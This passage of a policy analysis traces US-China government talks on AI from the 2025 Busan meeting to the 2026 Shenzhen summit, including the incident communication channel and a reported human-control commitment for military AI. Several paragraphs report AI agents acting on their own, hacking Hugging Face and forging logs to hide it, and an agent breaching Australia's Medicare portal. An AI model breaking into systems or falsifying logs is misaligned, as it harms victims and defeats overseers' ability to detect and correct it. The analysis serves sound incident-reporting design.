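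A private understanding remains possible, but it would be a strange one, because the United States tightened its controls in the same week that the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Beijing was refusing most of the chips on offer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders made no breakthrough there on chip controls or rare earths.

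## AI in the leaders' talks from Busan to Beijing

AI risk returned to the official agenda through the negotiators of the trade truce. At Busan in October 2025, Xi named AI as a possible field of cooperation. In Beijing the following May, he and Trump agreed to start government talks on it. Both governments left the agreement out of their formal accounts of the summit, and the talks had not begun by the end of August 2026.

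### Busan

The Chinese readout of the Busan meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), mentions AI once. According to the readout, Xi saw good potential for cooperation on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and wanted the responsible departments to talk to each other more. The ministry did not report what kind of work on AI he had in mind, and most of the other items on his list are police matters. The closing passage, on what both presidents agreed, covers the economy, trade, energy "and other fields", as well as exchanges between ordinary people, but does not mention AI.

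The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Busan deal covers only trade and fentanyl. Xi had made an offer of sorts, but neither account shows Trump taking it up. Caixin Global (2025) reported that He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer focused on carrying out the Busan terms in their December video call.

### Mythos and the first reports of talks

Two prominent Chinese figures, neither speaking for the government, called for cooperation on AI in early 2026, according to AI Safety in China. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, urged the US and Chinese governments to revive their official AI talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

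MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems first. The number with access grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese organizations could install published fixes, but they could not use Mythos to search their own software for flaws.

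According to Singer, Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale, and urged the industry to prepare. Singer expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. Each country's banks would then be exposed to models built by the other country's companies.

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks and might put them on the agenda for the leaders' talks in Beijing. Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report, said Bessent was leading the American side and Beijing had not yet named his counterpart. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* adds that China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. The planned subjects were unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks using open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals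 or terrorists. Officials were also discussing an AI hotline.

Neither government seems to have disclosed who first suggested the talks. Xi had raised AI at Busan, but Washington probably pushed for the talks in the spring, since it had a cabinet member in charge before Beijing had chosen anyone. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, also treats the United States as keener on talks. He thinks China saw that interest as a chance to extract concessions, according to the online magazine Domino Theory.

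American officials kept expectations low. On 10 May they told reporters that the leaders would discuss AI along with Iran, Taiwan and nuclear weapons (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026). They stopped short of discussing formal agreements (Talcott, 2026). On 13 May Bessent met He Lifeng in South Korea to prepare for the summit. Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* lists Liao and China's lead trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, among the officials there.

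### What American officials said about the summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 14 May, during the summit. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models from non-state actors. He thought the discussions were possible only because the United States was ahead. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, quotes him as saying that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance" and that he did not want to stifle innovation.

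He also said that Washington would use "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. This was an unpromising way to describe a joint protocol, because it left China little to do except adopt American rules. The same day, Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong published a warning that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

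Trump gave few details of what he and Xi had said about AI. On the flight home on 15 May he said that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of his remarks. He described these as "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". When a reporter asked whether they covered biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he answered, "Could be, yeah." His remarks are weak evidence for the details of the talks, since within one answer he said that Nvidia's H200 chip had not come up and then that it had.

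Asked about Chinese cyberattacks, Trump said he had told the Chinese side that America does "a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". His answer helps explain why Bessent's protocol was aimed at non-state actors. Two governments that hack each other can both want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals without giving up their own operations.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had travelled to Beijing with Trump, said at the end of May that the two countries had agreed to keep talking about AI guardrails (*Hegseth*, The Daily Signal, 2026). Like Bessent, he wanted guardrails and wanted the United States to keep its advantage.

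### What the official texts contain

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two readouts of the leaders' meetings, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), followed by a *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered questions about the summit at press conferences on 15, 18 and 19 May 2026. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

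| Date | Text | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Chinese readout of the main talks | nothing |
| 15 May | Chinese readout of the private meeting | nothing |
| 15 May | Guo, asked about AI outcomes | all parties should promote "open and inclusive" AI development |
| 15 May | Wang Yi's briefing | nothing |
| 17 May | White House fact sheet | nothing |
| 18 May | Guo, asked about the fact sheet | nothing |
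| 19 May | Guo, asked about AI talks | the leaders "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" |

Guo's sentence of 19 May is the nearest thing to an official record. Bessent had already said publicly that the two countries would start talking, so it is safe to say they agreed to hold talks. The rest is less certain. Only American officials described a protocol or a focus on non-state actors, while Guo spoke more broadly of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. None of the texts in the table gives a date, an agenda or the rank of the participants, and none mentions a hotline or renews the Lima statement.

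The trade results were much firmer. Both governments announced a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which the White House described as a way to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". According to AI Safety in China, Bessent ranked the AI talks with trade and investment as one of the summit's three most important achievements, but the White House announced only the other two. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, includes a list of the summit's outcomes compiled from the fact sheet and Wang's briefing, with no entry for AI.

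Neither government appears to have explained the omission. They had probably agreed to hold talks without settling the topics, and the fact sheet, whose title addresses it to "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", was used to announce aircraft and beef sales. Guo's evasive answer on 15 May suggests that Beijing had not yet approved any wording either.

Reaction in the Senate did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed to discuss the limits of the technology. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

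### Preparations over the summer

In May, Bessent said that meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks", but they did not. On 21 July, *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) reported that both sides were still in the early stages of preparing. Chen's sources expected Bessent to lead for the United States. Chinese officials needed another month to decide which ministries would attend.

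American policy had been changing in the meantime, which would have made it hard for negotiators sent in mid-June to explain American best practices. In June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary cybersecurity reviews of the most advanced models before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

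Analysts told Chen that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight ones. The last subject conflicts with Bessent's aim of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Nobody can recall published weights, so such a protocol would demand much more of Chinese developers than of American companies that keep theirs private. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry, and note that the Trump administration promotes open models itself. But an understanding was still possible, because Mythos had made Chinese authorities worry about hacking and they were considering limits on foreign access to their own strongest models.

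Later that week, Trump said that he and Xi would discuss AI. Asked about this on 24 July, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the "important consensus" that the two leaders had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). He presumably meant the May agreement to hold talks, and he gave no further details. Beijing had not commented publicly on the talks since May, according to Chen's July report. Bessent had threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions three days before Lin spoke, but China was evidently not going to cancel the talks over the threat.

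Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng then spoke by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's September visit. Bessent emphasized rare earths, farm products and the two new boards in a statement to Axios (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026).

Proposals for the AI talks became more specific in late August. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who co-chairs one of the unofficial Track 2 dialogues, took a direct role in official diplomacy by sounding out Chinese officials on the American proposals.

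In the last week of August, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide it. Around the same time, China's internet regulator warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks". An agreement to keep models away from criminals would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were acting on their own. The attack was a better argument for a channel for reporting incidents than anything the two governments had cited in May.

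According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the leaders' next summit. But the two sides had not yet settled the agenda or who would lead the Chinese side. The candidates were He Lifeng and Ding Xuexiang, a more senior official who coordinates technology policy. Chen's sources expected a meeting in mid-September, while a Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

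### Why the Treasury took the lead

No official seems to have explained why a treasury secretary should run talks on AI safety. Most likely, Bessent was chosen because he already ran the part of the relationship that was working. He had led the American side in pre-summit talks in March (Fortune's *Bessent leads U.S. talks with China ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026)), and MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, described him as the summit's American organizer. Wang Yi said in his briefing that a diplomatic channel was also active, but the State Department no longer had the envoy's post that handled AI under Biden. The threat to banks gave the Treasury another reason to be involved.

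CAISI, the obvious technical body to lead the talks, belongs to the Commerce Department. Putting it in charge would have given the talks to Howard Lutnick, Bessent's rival, and to the department that issues chip licences. It would have brought in more knowledge of AI models but kept the talks tied to the dispute over chips.

Bessent has more authority than the diplomats who arranged the Geneva meeting, because he can speak for Trump on the economic questions that matter most to Beijing. He also talks to He Lifeng every few months, so he can raise a disagreement about an agenda on the next trade call. The Geneva delegations had no such regular contact, and their talks ended after one session. According to The Decoder, Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for Biden, partly blames Beijing for sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. Replacing diplomats with finance officials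 still leaves out the technical agencies.

Technical agencies could discuss AI in more depth. Singer wants the two countries to begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. CAISI's staff could compare methods with Chinese researchers and would know which details to withhold. But they could not commit the US government to anything, and a vice-premier would have little reason to meet them. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore recommend delegations that pair senior officials with experts. The Treasury could lead such a delegation, and one of Chen's sources said in September that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, could attend.

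The main drawback of having the Treasury lead is that the same people bargain over tariffs, minerals and AI safety. If He Lifeng offered to have Chinese laboratories test their models for hacking ability in return for Washington approving better chips, a CAISI scientist would have to reply that he could not offer chips, whereas Bessent could take the proposal to Trump. Singer thinks the United States should reject any such exchange of "chips for safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks. Their advice is sound, but putting a different department in charge would not guarantee that it was followed, since the Chinese delegation also brought up export controls in Geneva.

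Tying AI to trade also makes the talks depend on the truce. A new dispute over rare earths could lead to the cancellation of a meeting about rogue AI agents, just when a working channel would be most useful. However, the Geneva channel lapsed even though it wasn't tied to trade. The trade teams will probably keep meeting as long as both leaders want the truce, while the diplomats had no similar assurance that their talks would continue.

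Military AI is the subject least suited to this arrangement. The Journal's report in May listed autonomous weapons among the planned topics, but neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has authority over them. Any commitment on these weapons would have to come from defence officials or from Trump and Xi.

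## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in Washington

On 20 September 2026, in New York, the two governments held their first official talks on AI since the Geneva meeting. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up the Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate texts that match closely on both points. Neither text defines an incident or requires either government to report one.

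### The New York talks

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The delegations went in at about 10:30 a.m. and the Chinese officials left shortly before 8 p.m., according to Caixin. The talks covered tariffs and the new Board of Trade as well as AI. Caixin also names two other Chinese officials who attended, trade negotiator Li Chenggang and vice finance minister Liao Min. It does not list China's science minister, who had been a possible participant, but its list is incomplete.

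Afterwards Treasury Secretary Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026). He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any cross-border activity. Financial regulators already warn each other when a bank with foreign branches gets into trouble.

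Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues relating to AI. By the next morning, Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the mechanism was an "initial outcome" of the talks and a precedent for other countries. This was premature because only Washington had endorsed the mechanism at that point.

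Greer said that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, Caixin reported. The same limit had not worked in Geneva, and it was even harder to enforce in New York, because the two sides also discussed trade there and Chinese officials could raise chips in that part of the talks.

Bessent said that the proposal would go to the two leaders at their summit. Trump had been resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. A notification mechanism does not require any American company to slow down, which probably made it one of the easier AI measures for him to accept.

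### The two texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. At about 11:30 that night, the White House announced one in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list of eight outcomes a little over four hours later.

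The table compares the American and Chinese wording on AI. The American wording comes from passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is translated from Xinhua's text.

| Point | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Their status | the two countries "established" them | the two sides "agreed to establish" them |
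| Purpose | to exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |
| Use of the name "super intelligence" | the leaders agreed on it | nothing |

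These are parallel texts, like those that followed the Lima meeting. Both give the same purpose for the Dialogue and say there is a channel. That is clear progress since May, when both governments left AI out of their formal accounts of the Beijing summit. The September texts also give a date for the next meeting, whereas Biden and Xi set no date when they agreed on AI talks at Woodside.

The Dialogue was less finished than the White House's word "established" suggests, as neither clause specifies who would lead the talks, how often they would take place or which subjects they would cover. Both texts refer to a "next" meeting, so both governments evidently counted the New York talks as the first. China's state radio described those talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. By that count, the Dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations, and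 the Geneva meeting belongs to a separate, discontinued series.

A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording, "by November", but not the Chinese wording, "in November". In late August a Treasury spokesperson had said that the two sides might meet in October, so Washington may have wanted to keep that option. IANS suggests that the "next exchange" meant Trump's meeting with Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between the two presidents could count as a session of the Dialogue, even with no technical officials present.

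AI is seventh on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The order is a poor guide to Beijing's priorities, because Chinese officials had described the AI talks beforehand as a major result for the summit. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), however, found more pomp than substance in the visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

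### The name "super intelligence"

Trump announced the new name for AI in a speech at the United Nations that September. According to IANS, he said all US documents would use "super intelligence", which he called "much more accurate", because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". By November the Commerce Department was using the new name for its AI export program and in announcements about chip controls.

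Trump and Xi agreed to talks about much more ordinary AI than the fact sheet's term "superintelligence" suggests. The talks could cover a hacking tool or an office assistant that does things it shouldn't. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that would far surpass people at almost every kind of thinking, and some of them fear that building one could lead to human extinction.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and CBS News both report, citing the White House, that the two leaders agreed on the new name. The Chinese documents do not support this claim. China's list uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, throughout, and Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "AI". Chinese has a term for superintelligence, so translation was not the obstacle. Trump's reason for the change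 also makes less sense in Chinese, because *rengong* means "man-made" and does not suggest a fake.

Perhaps Xi did not object to the Americans using the name, and the White House reported this as agreement. Either way, the claim deserves no more weight than other claims made by only one government.

For now the two names refer to the same technology, so the difference does not change what the governments promised. It could cause trouble if they ever draft a joint text. If they agreed to report every "SI incident" and a later American administration read "SI" as researchers do, almost every accident likely to happen in the next few years might fall outside the agreement.

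### How a warning would travel

The published texts settle only that the two governments will have some means of communicating about AI incidents. For a warning to be useful, somebody also has to detect the incident and judge it serious enough to report, one government has to send a message, and the other has to receive it and respond.

They may even have settled less than Washington wanted. In New York Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism", whereas both summit texts promise a "communication channel". A notification mechanism implies that governments are expected to report certain events, while a communication channel can exist without that expectation. Beijing may have insisted on the weaker wording, or the drafters may have seen no difference. But a week after the summit, an article about an interview with Bessent was still headlined *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system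 with China* (Brown, 2026). The headline would make sense if the governments had agreed to build a channel but not on when they had to use it.

The texts don't make anyone responsible for detecting incidents. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network, the company may see in its logs that the agent connected to an unfamiliar server but not know whose it is. The hospital may discover the intruder but be unable to tell that it is an AI agent, or an American one. The company's logs may also be false, since agents can forge them, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did. Open-weight models make detection even harder, because if someone in a third country runs a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, its developer, Moonshot, has no logs to check.

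The closest thing to a reporting threshold is Bessent's phrase about incidents that could affect national security. He was describing an American proposal, and neither AI clause repeats the phrase. It is also so vague that officials could disagree about whether it covers the theft of 10,000 medical records, or a model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing.

Other agreements are more definite. The United States and China both belong to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to notify others when a release of radioactive material may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. AI has no equivalent of a radiation reading, but the two governments could agree to ask whether a system entered a foreign network without permission, whether its operator has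 lost the ability to stop it, and whether it reached a bank, a hospital or a power grid. They might require a report if the answer to any two of these questions is yes.

The agreement also places no duty on companies, which will often be the first to know of an incident. In August, Washington suggested that laboratories "police themselves" and share information, which points towards voluntary reporting. A company would then have to volunteer embarrassing news to its own government, which would have to volunteer it to a rival. The Chinese state has more power to demand information from its companies, but they still might not report bad news promptly.

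Sending the message is technically the easiest part, but the texts leave almost all the details open. The White House's word "bilateral" suggests that messages would go directly from one government to the other. Neither clause specifies whether they would go by telephone or in writing, or which agency would send them. An urgent warning could not wait for Bessent's next trade call with He Lifeng, which may be weeks away. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer, so a warning sent at 3 p.m. on a Friday would arrive at 3 a.m. on Saturday. The channel therefore needs staff on duty around the clock at both ends, including translators who know the technical vocabulary. The glossary of AI terms from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would help them.

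Having a line does not guarantee that anyone will answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The obstacle was political, so better equipment would not have helped. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, which is a good reason to use the channel for small matters. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow test it every hour, so neither side is surprised by a message. If American and Chinese duty officers regularly exchanged reports of minor AI failures, they would have some basis for judging whether an alarming report was genuine.

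The receiving office also needs the authority to act. Neither side has publicly named an office. If China's were in the finance ministry, its staff would have to find the right people at the internet regulator, who would then have to contact the affected hospital. The channel may also overlap with a military one. The two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If an AI fault sent a naval drone off course, officials would need to know which channel to use.

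Neither text requires a government to acknowledge a warning, investigate it, stop a system or hold off on retaliating. Barack Obama and Xi went further in 2015, agreeing that each country should respond in good time to the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. They also agreed to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

Deciding what a warning should contain is hard because details that help a victim can also help a spy. If American officials told Beijing exactly how an agent got into a Chinese hospital's computers, they might reveal a flaw that American hospitals have too. To limit this risk, the two governments could agree in advance on a minimum message covering which system was involved, when the incident began, whether it was still going on, and which internet addresses the system had used. That would be enough for the victim to start looking and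 would give away relatively little.

### A Medicare-style breach in China

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Suppose the same agent had instead broken into a Chinese province's health insurance portal, and the incident channel had already been running.

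The warning would probably have depended on OpenAI. Even Australia, a close American ally, waited about three months to be told, which suggests that its own defenders had not recognised the breach. There is no strong reason to think that a Chinese provincial agency would have done better. If OpenAI did not notice the breach, the United States would have had no warning to send. If it noticed but said nothing until September, no warning would have gone through the channel all summer, without anyone breaking the agreement.

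If OpenAI had told Washington promptly, officials would have had to decide whether the breach could affect national security. It would probably not have qualified on its direct effects alone. But an American system breaking into a Chinese government database looks like espionage, and Beijing might respond as if it were. That risk is the strongest reason to report such a breach, even if the agent took little data, and a threshold based only on damage would not account for it.

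Washington would also have had a reason to keep quiet. American intelligence agencies break into Chinese networks on purpose, as Trump more or less admitted in May. If US officials volunteered that a company had caused one intrusion by accident, Chinese officials would ask about the others.

If Washington had sent the message anyway, Beijing might have suspected it was a cover story. OpenAI's logs could have helped show that the agent was acting on its own, but Chinese investigators would have had to trust logs supplied by an American company. They would also have wanted to know what the agent had copied and whether OpenAI had deleted it, but neither text obliges Washington to answer.

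Under the agreement as published, a breach like this one would probably produce no warning, most likely because the process would fail before any message reached the channel. If an American agent did something more destructive, such as shutting down a payment system in Shanghai, the victims would notice within minutes and both governments would want to talk. Beijing would already know that something had happened, so the channel would be valuable mainly as a way for Washington to explain it.

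### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that they were withholding the details. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

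There is no public sign that anyone told Beijing before the announcement. Beijing would have had the same hint as any other attentive observer, since on 2 December the National Security Agency publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to switch quickly to newer encryption standards.

Withholding the news would not have breached the September agreement. The discovery was not an accident, and no system had escaped anyone's control, so it probably does not count as an "incident". The discovery could still matter a great deal to Chinese banks if they rely on the affected algorithms. Washington has reason to be cautious, because even naming an algorithm would show Chinese codebreakers where to look. But a private warning that only advised Beijing to speed up its own switch would have revealed little more than the NSA's public notice did. The governments have not said whether the channel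 is meant for such warnings.

### Bessent's agenda and the two leaders

In a speech on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent set out an agenda for the Dialogue that included exchanging practices for testing AI models. An exchange is more promising than the worldwide rollout of American practices he described in May, because both sides would have something to contribute.

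Testing practices can mean several things, some much easier to share than others. CAISI could explain how it scores a model, how many attempts it allows and whether it leaves the developer's safeguards switched on. It would be far more reluctant to share its private test questions, which would lose their value if developers saw them. The simulated company network that CAISI and its British counterpart used to test Kimi K3 may fall in between. A Chinese laboratory that knew the design could check the result by building a similar network, which would not need to contain any secret flaws.

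An exchange of this kind could also help the incident channel. If both governments measured models' hacking ability on the same scale, one could warn the other that a model had gone missing and explain how dangerous it was in terms the other understood.

Both governments still face organizational obstacles. Bessent would need the help of CAISI, which answers to his rival Lutnick, and Beijing would have to decide which member of the China AI Safety and Development Association should represent China.

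On 1 October, China Economic Net, a state news site, published a commentary that gives some idea of what Beijing might want to discuss. It proposes work on assessing safety risks, keeping systems controllable, preventing malicious use and dealing with sudden hazards, which overlaps considerably with Bessent's agenda. The commentary also criticises technological and trade barriers, so the dispute over chips could easily return. Articles like this rarely differ much from official thinking, though they are not negotiating positions.

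Neither leader's public remarks fit this agenda perfectly. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and he was reluctant to add guardrails that might slow American companies down. That position allows for talks, warnings and an exchange of testing methods, which need not delay any product. But exchanging methods might eventually lead to a shared test that a model would have to pass before release, which would be much harder to reconcile with his position. On 20 November, after returning from Asia, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He would then have to decide whether to accept rules that slowed American companies down.

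Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. This sounded like a stronger commitment to safety than Trump's, but Xi did not say what it would require of Chinese developers. Two months earlier, one of them, Moonshot, had let anyone download Kimi K3 despite its weak safeguards. Chinese scholars have read Xi's statement broadly. Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that the two countries had a responsibility to manage the pace of AI development as well as its direction, though Trump does not want to negotiate over pace.

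## The Shenzhen summit and human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government appears to have published a text containing that commitment. There is also no public record of the Dialogue session due in November.

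### The Chinese and American accounts

Xinhua's Chinese-language readout is the fullest official record and includes one sentence on Xi's views on AI. He wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the readout, Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation.

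Beijing's readout gives Xi's remarks, then Trump's, then what both sides agreed. The only specific agreement is to draw up an action plan for what the two sides call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Beijing therefore presented human control of AI as Xi's position rather than a joint one.

The readout uses the Chinese word for superintelligence in Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI in Xi's. This is further reason to doubt the White House's September claim that both leaders had agreed on the new name.

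Two official English versions differ slightly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Trump's mention of super intelligence and translates the AI risks Xi warned of as "security risks". The version on the Chinese government's website, posted 44 minutes earlier, omits Trump's remark and translates Xi's phrase as "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either security or safety.

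The White House seems to have published no readout of its own. It promoted a Fox News interview in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), but Trump gave that interview a few hours before he met Xi, on the evening of 18 November, American time, which was the morning of the 19th in Shenzhen. Trump did not formally take questions in China either, as Ordoñez (2026) noted in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*. The American account of what the leaders said about AI therefore comes from later remarks by Trump and Bessent.

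### "Minimum guardrails"

According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC on 19 November, after his meeting with Xi, that the two had talked about super intelligence, that both had a strong interest in it, and that "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

BigGo Finance describes this as an agreement to *establish* guardrails, but Trump described only a shared opinion. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) follows his words more closely, reporting that the two men agreed guardrails were good. The term did not specify any particular rule, and could mean, for example, a promise to keep hacking tools away from criminals or a compulsory test before a company releases a model. Trump would probably have objected to the test, since he said the same day that he would not allow strong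 regulations to "control and suppress" the technology.

Eight weeks earlier, Trump had said nearly the opposite. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Xi's public position had hardly changed, as he called for human control of AI on both occasions. Trump's descriptions of what Xi thinks are therefore a poor guide to Chinese policy.

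### Bessent's account of the military commitment

Bessent described the commitment on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He called it very important, and AsiaOne reports that he counted it among the main achievements of the trip. He put it in three ways:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
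- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes, while the other two cover only major actions. An army could comply with the second and third while breaking the first many times a day. Bessent was answering questions on television, so it would be unfair to expect the precision of a treaty, but no better wording is available.

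No Chinese text published by 5 December appears to contain any of the three. Xi's sentence on human control is broad enough to include weapons, but it applies equally to a company's AI office assistant. Beijing's silence does not amount to a denial, since in May it left the agreement on AI talks out of its summit readouts and confirmed it four days later, when a reporter asked. The substance should not have been difficult for Xi to accept either, because China had written in its 2025 arms control white paper that all relevant weapons systems must stay under human control.

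One plausible explanation is that Xi made his general point about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent then described the exchange in military terms. Bessent had already raised a similar idea in his speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com. Alternatively, the presidents may have agreed on something more precise that Beijing had not yet decided how to word. The Chinese readout lists four of the officials who accompanied Xi, including Wang Yi and He Lifeng, but nobody from the armed forces.

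Under either explanation, the evidence for a specific military commitment is a statement by one American official, who has no authority over weapons. Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

### Comparison with the Lima statement

Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment was narrower, but both governments published it in matching words.

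| | Lima statement (2024) | Bessent's account (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | both governments' published accounts | remarks by one American official |
| What it covers | the decision to use nuclear weapons | any military decision by AI, or only "major" actions |
| What humans must do | keep "control" | be "involved" |
| Means of checking | none | none |
| Key words left undefined | "human control" | "involved", "autonomous", "major" |

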